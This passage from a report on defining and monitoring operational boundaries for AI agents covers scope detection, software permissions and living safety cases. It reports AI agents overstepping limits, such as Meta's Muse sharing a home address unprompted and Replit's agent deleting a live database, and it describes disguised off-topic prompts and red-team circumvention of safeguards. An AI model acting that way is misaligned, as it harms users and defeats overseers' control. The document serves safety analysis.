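where T(s) is the agent's autonomy, A(s) is the set of actions available to it and R(s) is the data it can reach. An agent may exceed the autonomy ceiling only by passing a stated gate. Software has to make the other actions unavailable, since a policy that merely forbids them is not enough. The platform also keeps an unalterable record of the permissions each session had.

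As with the refund limit on the shop's chatbot, one breach is enough to disprove the ceiling, but proving it by testing is much harder. Even if 3,000 randomly chosen sessions showed no breach, a platform with 100,000 daily sessions could still have almost 100 breaches a day. Hsu and colleagues therefore base the claim on how the platform is built, and use adversarial tests to search for counterexamples.

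Each agent on the platform still has its own profile, which refers to the platform's profile. The platform can generate most of a Level 1 profile automatically, and one independent check of the platform covers the shared safeguards for every agent. But one defect in the platform's claim voids every profile that depends on it. The paper lists this concentration of risk as a limitation and states that nobody has settled how to run adversarial tests on so many agents.

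The approach also requires a closed registry of tools. Firms with many old systems may be unable to list every tool an agent can use, and the paper recommends close scrutiny of firms that can't, whatever tier they claim.

A ceiling covers only containment. It could stop an employee's agent from emailing a client, but not from putting a wrong interest rate in a draft that the employee then sends. Somebody still has to define the agent's own domain and write tests to cover how well it does its work.

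### Consumer agents and connected accounts

Consumer agents are a harder case because the person who configures the deployment is a member of the public. In September 2026 OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots, which it describes in *Introducing dots* as "built to handle everything". *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. The examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* include noticing a higher internet bill, looking for apartments, rearranging volunteers' shifts and finding leads for a small business.

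S(D) is difficult to fill in for such an agent because there is no list of use cases and the available actions depend on the user's accounts. A Dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). There are about eight million possible pairs of these apps, and many users will connect more than two.

Autonomy also varies, because users set a goal and decide what the agent may do on its own (Fried, 2026, *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*). A Dot might therefore be at T2 when it buys something and closer to T3 when it works in the background, but S(D) allows only one tier. It is also unclear who the accountable owner would be, because the user chooses the accounts and the rules but, unlike OpenAI, cannot test the model.

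A platform ceiling fits Dots better, and OpenAI already imposes something like one. TechSpot reports that a Dot can use only read-only tools when it does background research nobody asked for, and that users must change their own passwords. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists a separate check before Dots act among OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase, a claim that a single unchecked purchase would disprove.

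That check is limited evidence of human control. Users see the items and the total, choose a card and approve the purchase with a step such as a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). The scan shows that the user was present, but not that they read the order. OpenAI could track how often users reject or change a purchase, as a bank would for its analysts. The ceiling may also rise, because OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

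TechSpot reports that Meta's agent Muse gave a user's home address to a person on Facebook Marketplace without permission and invited them over. Selling something online normally involves messaging strangers, so a limit on classes of action would have had to either allow this message or forbid all messages to strangers. A rule against sharing the address without approval could have prevented the incident, but only if someone had thought of the rule beforehand and software had enforced it.

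Dots have also changed quickly. They first ran on the model GPT-6 Astra, and in November OpenAI began routing tasks to models that use less computing power. On 2 December it extended Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month and to users in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Under the rules for banks, the change of models and the new jurisdictions would each probably have voided a profile, so Dots would have needed at least two new profiles in just over two months.

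Changing the model can matter a great deal here. The day before it announced Dots, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer model that was more persistent at completing tasks, because of concern about unauthorised actions.

Other companies can change the boundary too. Amazon has blocked Muse from shopping on its site and is working to block agents from OpenAI and Google. If it succeeds, Dots will lose part of their environment without any decision by OpenAI or the user.

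### What the deployer still has to work out

Hsu and colleagues have published a design but have not yet reported a trial of it. Their first test will be whether two institutions describe the same deployment in the same words. If they don't, a regulator comparing the two profiles could conclude that the risks differ when only the wording does.

The paper also warns that test environments leave out some of the complexity of real use, and that firms have an incentive to classify their agents favourably. The first two levels depend on firms assessing themselves, and the third needs rules on independence that do not exist yet. The measures of human approval need calibration, and workers need protection from employers who might use these measures to justify punishing them. The lists of use cases, actions and safeguards will also need constant upkeep.

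A profile covers only operational reliability and leaves fairness, explainability, data governance, consumer compliance and cybersecurity to other frameworks. An alert agent could therefore keep its profile even if it recommended more reports about customers of one nationality.

Setting the boundary around the deployment solves much of the problem for actions and permissions. The list of action classes is short, software can enforce it, and an assessor can check it without knowing every request the agent will receive. This works only where the firm can list the agent's tools, but a developer can't offer even this much for a model that thousands of customers will connect to different systems.

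Setting the boundary around a deployment moves most of the difficulty of defining the domain from the model's developer to the deployer. This is an improvement, because a bank, for example, is better placed than the developer to describe and test its own use. But the bank may never have written down much of what it knows about its customers and procedures.

In *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, studied this problem with organisations in education, health care and finance. These partners often came to them with an AI system that worked but was too generic. Some of the rules the system needed were in laws and guidelines. Others existed only in professional judgement, such as a teacher's sense of how much evidence shows that a pupil has understood a concept, and someone had to make these explicit before a system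 could apply them.

Some rules became clear only during use. An audit office began with written assessment criteria, but its auditors found inconsistencies in them while working with the AI model and refined them. The evidence comes from a few cases, and Xu and colleagues were demonstrating their own method, but it suggests that a careful deployer should expect to revise its first description of the domain even if the model stays the same.

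A bank can assign staff to that work and pay for an independent assessor, but someone who connects an email account and a payment card to a Dot can do neither, and may discover an unwritten rule only when the agent breaks it. For consumer agents, much of the difficulty therefore falls back on the provider. The provider can set and test an upper limit for all users, but it is unlikely to have tested the combination of accounts that any one user has connected.

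## Recognising when a system has left its boundary

An operational boundary is useful during operation only if someone or something can tell when the system crosses it. Scope detection means deciding, while a system runs, whether a request or situation lies inside that boundary. A bank that limits its agent to certain money-laundering alerts needs scope detection for every new case, which is why an Agent Reliability Profile includes a minimum standard for recognising cases outside the domain.

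### Out of scope, unusual or harmful

Developers already have detectors for unusual inputs and filters for harmful requests, but neither can replace scope detection. The hospital's translation tool shows how the three differ.

| Request to the translation tool | Out of scope | Unusual | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a discharge letter into Spanish | No | No | No |
| Translate a letter garbled by a faulty scanner | No | Yes | No |
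| Choose which of two doses a patient should take | Yes | No | No |
| Write a poem about nurses | Yes | No | No |
| Explain how to make nerve gas | Yes | No | Yes |

The standard technique for finding unusual inputs is out-of-distribution detection. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) defines it as detecting inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data. This can approximate scope detection for a model trained only on conditions inside its operational design domain (ODD). It works poorly for language models because they are trained on so much of the web that few requests, including questions about doses, differ from their training data, even when those requests are out of scope.

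Harm filters miss questions that fall outside a system's boundary but aren't malicious. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of a clinical research platform whose language model should only answer questions about configuration and documentation. If a user asks it for a diagnosis, the answer could breach regulations or professional norms even if it is technically correct.

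### Written instructions

The simplest method is to describe the boundary in the system prompt, the text a developer places before the conversation. The model processes these instructions together with the user's request, then generates either an answer or a refusal. This needs no extra software, but the same model has to detect the requests it should refuse and answer the rest.

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works. It used system prompts for 21 agents, such as a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each prompt set out a role, permitted and forbidden behaviour, examples and a standard refusal. Each agent received 50 legitimate questions in English and 3,351 off-topic ones from a general knowledge exam. Another model then rewrote the off-topic questions to look relevant to the agent without changing what they asked. The table shows some of the English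 results, in percent.

| Model | Legitimate questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 |

The newest of these models date from 2025, so the rates do not describe current models. The best models did well even then, but a good score on plain questions did not guarantee a good score on disguised ones. Lei and colleagues also caution that a high score is necessary but not sufficient. They used another disguise, which they did not publish, to get versions of ChatGPT and Claude to answer a coding question outside the agent's role.

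Most of the off-topic questions were harmless, so the test measures how well models stay within a boundary rather than how much harm they cause by leaving it. Lei and colleagues argue that an agent that answers a forbidden but harmless question "has fundamentally lost control". That seems too strong, since a model might ignore a rule about exam questions and still obey one about payments.

An agent that answers one off-topic question can become more likely to answer the next. In a follow-up test, Llama-3.3, acting as a human resources assistant, at first refused 69 percent of disguised off-topic questions. Once it had answered one, it refused only 3 percent of those that followed, and its refusals of plain off-topic questions fell from nearly 100 percent to 53 percent. Tests that ask each question in a fresh conversation may therefore understate how often an agent answers off-topic questions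 in a long one.

A reminder placed after the user's question can help a model refuse disguised questions, but it can also make the model accept fewer legitimate ones. When Lei and colleagues told models to disregard the text above and focus on the system prompt, Llama-3.3 refused 85 percent of disguised questions, up from 4, and still accepted 98 percent of legitimate ones. With the same reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 94 percent of disguised questions, up from 37, but accepted only 57 percent of legitimate ones, down from 97.

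Developers who control a model's parameters can also train it to refuse requests outside its boundary. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) tested this on small models that are now old. In one experiment, a model was supposed to accept six kinds of language task and reject everything else. With instructions alone, it rejected 70 percent of mathematics and programming requests and 42 percent of other out-of-scope requests. After fine-tuning on examples that included refusals of mathematics and programming, it rejected 95 percent of those requests but only 28 percent of the other out-of-scope requests. More varied examples helped in other experiments, but no set of examples can include everything outside a boundary.

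### A separate classifier

A developer can instead give the job to a second, smaller model that never answers the user. It compares the request with the system prompt and estimates the probability that the request is off-topic. If the probability exceeds a chosen threshold, the software refuses the request or passes it to a person. The developer can update this classifier without retraining the main model.

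Before release, a developer has no real user requests on which to train a classifier to detect off-topic requests. In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) instead had GPT-4o write more than two million pairs of system prompts and user requests, half of them off-topic. On about 17,000 pairs held back for testing, their best classifier caught 99 percent of off-topic requests, and 99 percent of the requests it flagged were off-topic. GPT-4o, when prompted to detect off-topic requests itself, caught 97 percent, and 94 percent of the requests it flagged were off-topic.

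Half the test requests were off-topic, so these figures imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 1 percent of legitimate requests, compared with about 6 percent for GPT-4o. Its main advantage was fewer false alarms. But the test requests came from the same source as the training data. When Chua and colleagues paired harmful requests from three other collections with random specialised system prompts, the classifier caught only 74 to 83 percent. A second design caught 86 to 99 percent, although it had done slightly worse on the original synthetic test.

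The method also needs a narrow system prompt. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that "off-topic" means little if the prompt allows users to chat about anything, as a general assistant's prompt might.

### Signals from inside the model

A detector can also use a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a request. Yunis and colleagues trained a small classifier, called a probe, on these numbers. In the experiment with six language tasks, the probe rejected all the mathematics and programming requests and 91 percent of the other out-of-scope requests, but it also rejected 19 percent of legitimate ones.

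That probe needed examples from both sides of the boundary. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, proposed a method in May 2026 that needs only in-scope examples. It has four steps:

1. Run a text through the model and record the activations at each layer, meaning each successive stage of processing.
2. Translate them into about 16,000 "features" with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into parts people can often interpret, such as "business acquisitions".
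3. Average each feature over the text, discard features that are active in almost any text, and keep the ten strongest at each layer.
4. Use the in-scope examples to estimate which features tend to follow which from one layer to the next, then score new texts by how unlikely their transitions are.

Let p(j | i) be the estimated probability that feature j is active at one layer, given that feature i was active at the layer before. The score of a text x is then

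S(x) = average of −log p(j | i),

taken over all pairs of active features in neighbouring layers. A high score means that the text produces transitions that were rare among the in-scope examples.

Shaheen and Mendelson tested this on the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's small model Gemma 2. They compared it with a method that measures how much more likely a text is under a fine-tuned copy of the model than under the original. The table shows the percentage of in-scope texts that each detector wrongly flagged when its threshold was set to catch 95 percent of out-of-scope texts.

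| In scope | Out of scope | New method (2B / 9B) | Comparison method (2B / 9B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from a reasoning test | 3 / 5 | 0.2 / 0.3 |
| Newsgroup posts | Film reviews | 62 / 34 | 0.7 / 1.7 |
| One of four news categories | The other three | 3–51 / 31–59 | 67–80 / 70–79 |
| 150 specific kinds of request | Other requests | 83 / 48 | 56 / 64 |

The comparison method was far better at separating very different texts, while the new one was better at separating news categories. Neither was much use on the 150 kinds of request, which range from banking queries to mechanical instructions. Shaheen and Mendelson explain that many different requests activate the same features because the features are too coarse. This is a serious limitation because deployment boundaries often depend on fine distinctions, such as between translating a dose and recommending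 one.

Some apparent errors came from how the articles were categorised. A detector trained on business news accepted articles filed under science and technology, but many of these were about company earnings, including a report of higher profits at Intel. Whether such an article is out of scope depends on who filed it, so improving the detector would not resolve these cases.

Internal signals can also indicate whether the model has picked up the information it needs for a particular prediction. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes such a check for aircraft. An image may fall within the ODD and produce a confident output even though the internal features on which the prediction normally relies are missing. The proposed check would discard that prediction, which a check on the ODD alone would accept.

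### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if few requests are out of scope. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are out of scope, and a detector catches 95 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It flags 95 requests correctly and 495 wrongly, so only about 16 percent of its alarms are right.

In general, if a share b of requests is out of scope, and the detector catches a share r of those and wrongly flags a share f of the others, then

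share of alarms that are right = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

If 10 percent of requests were out of scope instead of 1 percent, about 68 percent of the same detector's alarms would be right. For Chua and colleagues' best classifier, the share of alarms that are right would fall from 99 percent on its balanced test to about 50 percent if only one request in 100 were off-topic. If the detector had the larger Gemma model's error rate on the 150 kinds of request, it would wrongly stop almost 4,800 requests to catch 95, and about 2 percent of its alarms would be right.

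How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after each alarm. If the hospital's tool only asks the user to confirm that the text is a discharge letter, 495 needless questions may be tolerable. If a staff member spends two minutes checking each alarm, 590 alarms take almost 20 hours, and staff who find that five out of six are false may stop checking carefully. To catch 95 percent of the requests outside the boundary and be right in nine out of ten alarms, the detector could wrongly flag only about one legitimate request in 1,000.

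A deployer therefore needs to know how common out-of-scope requests are before choosing a threshold. It can't learn this by counting alarms alone, since most of them may be false. It could have people label a random sample of requests, including ones the detector let through.

### Permissions enforced in software

For actions, software can avoid much of this uncertainty. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent in a test called τ²-Bench that could cancel a flight the customer had already taken, because the rule against doing so appeared only in its prompt. To enforce the rule by permission, a programmer makes the cancellation function look up the flight first and reject the model's request with an error if any part of the flight has been flown.

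Hong and colleagues examined the rules for the airline agent, an in-car assistant and an assistant for medical records. They judged that ordinary software could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant rules, or 74 percent. Simple checks, such as comparing the name on a ticket with the customer's, were enough for 95 percent of those 93. The share that software could enforce was lowest for the medical rules, at 34 of 57, but a language model had generated those rules, so they may not resemble a real hospital's.

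When the enforceable rules appeared only in the prompt, the agents broke them in 20 to 78 percent of tasks. Software checks eliminated these violations without reducing the share of tasks completed, possibly because an error message prompts the agent to try something permitted. Better models also break fewer rules. On τ²-Bench, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs with a violation from 52 to 20 percent. Newer models may do better still, but a low violation rate does not make forbidden actions impossible.

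Software could not enforce the remaining rules, which concerned tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation and common sense. One rule barred the airline agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asked for it. A programmer could enforce this by blocking the compensation function until the customer typed the exact word "compensation", but that would change the rule's meaning, because a customer who wrote "I want my money back" would get nothing.

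Permissions also do not detect when a system has left its scope. An airline agent that gives tax advice uses no forbidden function, so no permission check would stop it. Permissions limit the damage when scope detection fails, but only for actions the deployer has thought to restrict, and those are easier to anticipate when the agent has few tools. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 tests of agent safety, of which 55 covered general-purpose agents. None of those 55 set out checkable rules that applied across tasks.

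Companies use both approaches. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026. Sixteen let users configure limits such as permitted folders, 15 asked for approval of individual actions, and 14 accepted written policies. When those policies are in ordinary language, enforcement depends on the model complying with them, which Wang, Li and Tian compare to asking an agent to promise to behave.

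Configured limits are firmer, but they tend to widen, because users click "always allow" and products rarely narrow the permissions again. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database. The paper traces this to a configuration that gave the agent write access during development work, so software could have enforced the configured limit perfectly and still allowed the deletion.

### Checking driving conditions with vision-language models

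Physical systems have to detect conditions as well as requests. Engineers could train a separate detector for every entry in a car's ODD, but this takes a great deal of work, and each new entry would need another detector. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models, which process both images and text, could detect these conditions from written descriptions alone.

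Researchers collected ten photographs of each of 232 conditions, including road markings, signs and types of weather, and asked AI models to identify the conditions. Given a plain list of conditions, GPT-4o found the labelled one in 40 percent of images. Dividing the list among five specialist prompts with step-by-step instructions raised this to 73 percent. When GPT-4o had to identify the type of road first and then choose from conditions that suited it, the rate was only 22 percent, probably because early mistakes carried over. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reached 73 percent with the best prompts.

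Ünal and colleagues consider this too low for a car to rely on by itself, though good enough to help people audit routes beforehand. A car sees a sign in many successive frames, so it might miss fewer than 27 percent of conditions, unless the model fails on the same kind of sign every time. Most of the photographs were taken in daylight, and the models are no longer current. Newer models might do better, but they would need the same test, including at night.

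This first test did not measure false alarms. On a second set of street images with fewer and more common categories, Gemini found 98 percent of the labelled objects, but only 71 percent of its detections were right. GPT-4o found 92 percent of the objects, and 82 percent of its detections were right. False alarms can be dangerous, because a car that wrongly detects that it has left its ODD may stop in dense traffic.

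### What should happen to the safety claim

The position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a strict rule. When a system leaves its certified ODD, it loses every guarantee that depends on that ODD, even if it is physically capable of continuing.

In one example, a language model directs a care robot to visit three residents. One layer of software checks the plan against instructions and policies before the robot observes anything. The next checks whether current conditions are inside the operational design domain (ODD), and the last controls movement and force. Each layer assumes that the previous layer's guarantee holds. If a clinical procedure is under way in one room, the middle layer blocks that visit and the robot can continue with the others.

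The probability that the whole system is safe is then

P(safe) = P(plan is acceptable) × P(conditions are inside the ODD, given an acceptable plan) × P(movement is safe, given both).

With illustrative values of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.99, the result is about 0.96. If the robot enters a stairwell outside its ODD, the last value no longer applies, because engineers estimated it for conditions inside the ODD. The robot may still move safely, but nobody has evidence for the 0.96 there. This applies the logic of an ODD to a chain of claims, and it prevents a deployer from citing test results for conditions the tests never covered.

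The rule is logically sound but harder to apply, because a guarantee lapses when the robot crosses the boundary, whether or not the software detects the crossing. With the detector from the earlier example, five of every 100 crossings would go undetected, and the robot would keep operating under a guarantee that no longer held. False alarms would suspend valid guarantees. Bensalem and colleagues report no experiment that shows how often either error would occur. They also warn that if several layers rely on the same language model, one fault can make them all fail at once.

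Ideally, guarantees would weaken gradually when conditions differ only slightly from those assumed. This requires measuring how far conditions are from those assumptions, which is possible for light levels or speed but not yet for the meaning of a plan.

### When the boundary itself is wrong

All these methods enforce the boundary as written and cannot show whether it is right. Even a perfect scope detector would have raised no alarm when Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes, because the company's operational design domain (ODD) did not mention lane closures. A vision-language model could have checked for closures only if an engineer had included them in its list of conditions.

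A general-purpose model may have no written boundary to enforce. In *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) consider it "practically impossible" to construct an equivalent of the operational design domain (ODD) for such a model. A detector can still enforce a narrower boundary written by a deployer, but it will reproduce any mistakes in that boundary.

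*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) starts from the model's performance instead. It defines a model's scope as the set of inputs for which its output is correct:

D = {x : the model's output for x is correct}.

A perfect monitor would reject every input outside D and so catch every error. To build one, engineers would need a way to recognise wrong answers without already knowing the right ones. A scope detector, which checks inputs against the written boundary O, is more practical, but it will let through any inputs in O that lie outside D.

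D also changes when the developer replaces the model. Suppose the hospital's supplier releases a version that makes more mistakes with children's doses. The letters look the same as before, so the scope detector still accepts them, and the errors reach patients without triggering an alarm.

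## What dynamic assessment is and whether it can keep a boundary current

The hospital would discover the new mistakes only if someone checked its translations again after the update. Dynamic assessment means assessment that continues after release and can change the operational boundary. If it works, the boundary doesn't have to be perfect at the start, because later evidence will correct it.

### Four activities called "dynamic"

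The word covers four activities, and an organisation can do some of them without the others.

The hospital could repeat its tests by running the original 3,000 letters through the new version and checking the results. This would show whether the model had become worse at letters like those, but not how well it handles kinds of letter that the hospital did not send at the time.

It could also reassess the tool after an event, such as a supplier's update or a patient's complaint. The assessors can then choose new tests that suit the event, but only if someone tells them about it.

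With continuous monitoring, the hospital would collect measurements from real use, such as the share of translations that nurses correct. These measurements cover the letters patients actually receive, but they capture only what the hospital has chosen to measure.

Finally, the hospital could redraw the boundary by changing the written statement of where its safety claim applies. It might exclude letters about children, or add Portuguese after testing it.

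A company can test and monitor for years without ever changing its boundary. If a chart shows more errors in children's letters, children are not protected until the hospital stops using the tool for those letters.

A system can also be dynamic while its boundary stays fixed. Weyns and Andersson (2023), in *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain*, describe a network of battery-powered sensors whose radios have three power settings. The software raises the power when interference increases and lowers it when interference falls, to save the batteries. These adjustments happen inside an operational design domain (ODD) that allows at most 30 data packets per second. To reach 40, engineers would have to add a new mechanism and extend the ODD. Weyns and Andersson call the first kind of change "adaptation" and the second "evolution".

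### What makes a boundary stale

A boundary can become outdated for at least five reasons, and in the last of them the system has not changed at all.

| What changes | Example | Effect on the old boundary |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The hospital's supplier releases a version that makes more mistakes with children's doses | It includes letters that the tool no longer translates safely |
| The tools | An administrator gives a bank's alert agent write access to case files | The agent can take actions that nobody tested |
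| The users | The hospital opens a children's ward and sends many more letters about children | The overall error rate rises although the model is the same |
| The surroundings | Someone publishes a new way around a model's safeguards | Earlier tests overstate how well the safeguards work |
| Knowledge of the risk | Anthropic finds in August that a test in January reached real systems | The claim was already wrong when the test began |

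Changes to the model and its tools are usually the easiest to detect, because someone makes them deliberately and software can record them. New knowledge about a risk comes with no such record, so a list of reassessment triggers limited to updates and permissions would miss it.

A boundary can also become too narrow. If a better model can handle letters that the hospital excluded a year ago, patients may be waiting for a human translator with no gain in safety.

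### Safety cases that continue after release

In industries such as aerospace and nuclear power, safety engineers start the safety case while designing a system and keep it up to date until they take the system out of service. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) recommended the same for the most capable general-purpose models in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. They call the safety case a "living document" and want it to specify which changes to the model or its deployment would require an update.

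They also want developers to track measurements that bear on particular claims, an idea they take from Koopman's work on driverless cars. UL 4600, a safety standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, calls these measurements safety performance indicators. Suppose a developer claims in a safety case that a model refuses 99.9 percent of requests for help with a weapon. After release, the developer samples real requests and finds that the model refuses only 99 percent. Ten times as many requests are getting through as the developer claimed, so the developer must revise that claim and every conclusion that depends on it.

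An ordinary performance figure does not set a limit or a response to crossing it. For example, a developer could report the refusal rate every month without saying which rate would be too low or what would happen if it fell that low.

Buhl and colleagues suggested updating a safety case at regular intervals, after triggers such as a new way around the safeguards, or both. But they called for research on when and how developers should make these updates after release. They also acknowledged that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

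### One indicator, from threshold to revised claim

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial answer. It describes a hypothetical AI assistant that could help amateurs cause large-scale harm if its safeguards failed. The developer promises to keep the added risk below a threshold, T, for as long as the assistant is available.

The developer cannot wait to count disasters, so it measures something that comes earlier. It pays a "red team", a group of people who try to get around the safeguards, and records how long they need to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. Time spent on this makes an attempt slower and more likely to fail. A mathematical model then converts the red team's times into an estimate of risk. In simplified form, the risk that the assistant adds each year is

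U = a · D · (p₁ − p₀),

where a is the expected number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, and p₁ and p₀ are the average chances of success with and without the assistant.

Suppose, for illustration, that people make 100 attempts a year and each success does £50 million of damage. If the chance of success is 1 percent without the assistant and 1.2 percent with it, the assistant adds £10 million of expected damage a year, which is below a threshold of £25 million.

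Now someone publishes a method that defeats the safeguards. The red team tries it and needs far less time than before. The developer's model predicts that the chance of success will eventually rise to 1.8 percent, which would put the added damage at £40 million a year. The risk will not reach that level immediately, because an attempt takes weeks or months.

Under the policy Clymer and colleagues propose, the developer has one month to respond. It first tries to repair the safeguards and has the red team test them again. If the estimated chance of success falls to 1.3 percent, the added damage is £15 million, and the original claim stands with new evidence. If the repair fails, the developer restricts access, for example to organisations whose identity it has checked. It then estimates the risk again and, if the result is below £25 million, narrows the boundary by revising the claim to cover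 only those organisations.

Clymer and colleagues tested the one-month limit in a simulation in which all safeguards suddenly failed. The risk took three months to pass the threshold, so a response within one month would be fast enough if the developer noticed the failure within two. They recommend running the red team continuously, because safeguards can become less effective as more people look for ways around them and it is hard to estimate how the risk changes between occasional tests. The one-month and three-month periods are illustrative, and they describe their risk model as a toy with highly uncertain inputs. The sequence is still useful because it connects a measurement to a limit, a deadline and a change in who may use the system.

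### What others have added, and the critique from York

*Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) applies similar reasoning to groups of AI agents. It finds that a deployment's rules, including those about who bears a loss, affect how safely the agents behave. It proposes approving a rule only if the rates of collapse and exploitation stay below stated limits in tests in that deployment. Any change to the resources, model, prompt or rule would require a new approval. The benchmark numbers are not expected to apply elsewhere, and the paper recommends that each deployer repeat the procedure with its own agents.

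This is clearer than Buhl and colleagues were about when to update, but a strict reading would create a lot of work. A team that edited its prompt daily would need a new approval each time. The Agent Reliability Profile for banks avoids some of this work by allowing partial retests.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York, a centre of safety-case research, object to the way AI researchers have adopted safety cases in general. In their view, most safety cases for frontier models try to justify releasing a finished product by showing that tests found nothing wrong. Aerospace engineers base their case for an aircraft on design decisions made throughout its development as well as on test results. A case written at the end can become "paper safety", which only confirms a decision already made.

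They would divide the argument about each hazard into development, deployment and the period after deployment. If a model contains too much information about weapons, for example, the developer would have to explain what it did about that information in the training data, how it trained the model to refuse, and what it monitors after deployment.

The criticism applies only partly to the misuse example. Clymer and colleagues continue the assessment after release, but they begin with a trained assistant and say little about earlier choices. Buhl and colleagues asked developers to start the case during development. The York researchers acknowledge this but consider the treatment brief. The York paper is mostly about how to build the argument, and gives little guidance on which measurement should force a developer to change it.

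Their point still matters for keeping a boundary current. When an indicator passes its limit, a developer that recorded the reasons for its earlier decisions can look for the reason that was wrong, while one that has only a list of passed tests may not know where to start.

### Calculating the boundary from operating data

Besides revising the argument about a boundary in a safety case, engineers can recalculate the boundary itself as new records arrive. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, describes one way to do this for numerical conditions such as speed and altitude.

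The method starts with recorded conditions that belong inside the ODD. Each record gets a bell-shaped zone around it, so that a new condition x scores close to 1 near the record and close to 0 far away. If αᵢ(x) is the score from record i, the overall score is

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

A condition that scores 0.6 from one record and 0.5 from another therefore gets 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. It counts as inside the ODD if its overall score reaches a threshold. Engineers decide what share of valid conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake, then use held-back records to set the threshold. They can also enter conditions known to be outside the ODD. If one of these scores too high, the algorithm repeatedly shrinks whichever zone contributes most to its score until the condition is safely outside.

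This makes updating quick and ensures that the same data always give the same boundary. The researchers tested the method on artificial examples and a real aviation problem. But the algorithm does not determine whether a condition is safe, so someone has to label each record as inside or outside the boundary and resolve any conflict when the same condition has both labels.

The boundary also has the same shape whether a condition is recorded once or a thousand times. That is reasonable for deciding which conditions lie inside it, but the risk within the boundary depends on how often each condition occurs.

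### Adding probabilities

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, attaches probabilities to the conditions in an operational design domain (ODD), because measured accuracy depends on how often each condition appears in the test. In a simple example, an image classifier recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs, and its developer has promised a customer 90 percent accuracy. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94 percent. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86 percent. Both tests are correct, but the first tester would accept the classifier and the second would reject it. With the actual proportions in Germany, about four cats to every three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7 percent.

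In general, if a share wₖ of cases belongs to group k, and the error rate in that group is eₖ, then

overall error rate = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ.

The hospital could use this formula before it opens its children's ward. Suppose the model makes a dangerous error in one of every 2,000 letters about adults and one of every 50 about children. If 1 percent of letters are about children, the overall rate is about 0.7 per 1,000, which meets a limit of one per 1,000. If 10 percent are about children, the rate is about 2.5 per 1,000, which exceeds it. The hospital can calculate this without translating another letter and exclude children's letters from the start.

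Reweighting works only while the error rate within each group stays the same, so the hospital needs new tests after a model update. The hospital must also have already tested enough letters about children to know the error rate for that group.

Specifying how each condition depends on all the others quickly becomes unmanageable. In Wiesbrock's method, engineers provide simpler information, such as how common each type of weather is and how one factor influences another, and the method calculates the rest. He demonstrates this with automatic trains. For a general-purpose model, a developer would need a list of uses before it could estimate how common each one was, so the method is more promising for a single deployment.

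### Four premises

The case for dynamic assessment depends on four premises:

1. Someone can observe the changes that matter.
2. Assessment is faster than change.
3. The tests measure what matters.
4. Someone with authority acts on the result.

All four have to hold for the same change. If each held for nine changes out of ten, independently of the others, assessment would correct the boundary after only about 66 percent of changes.

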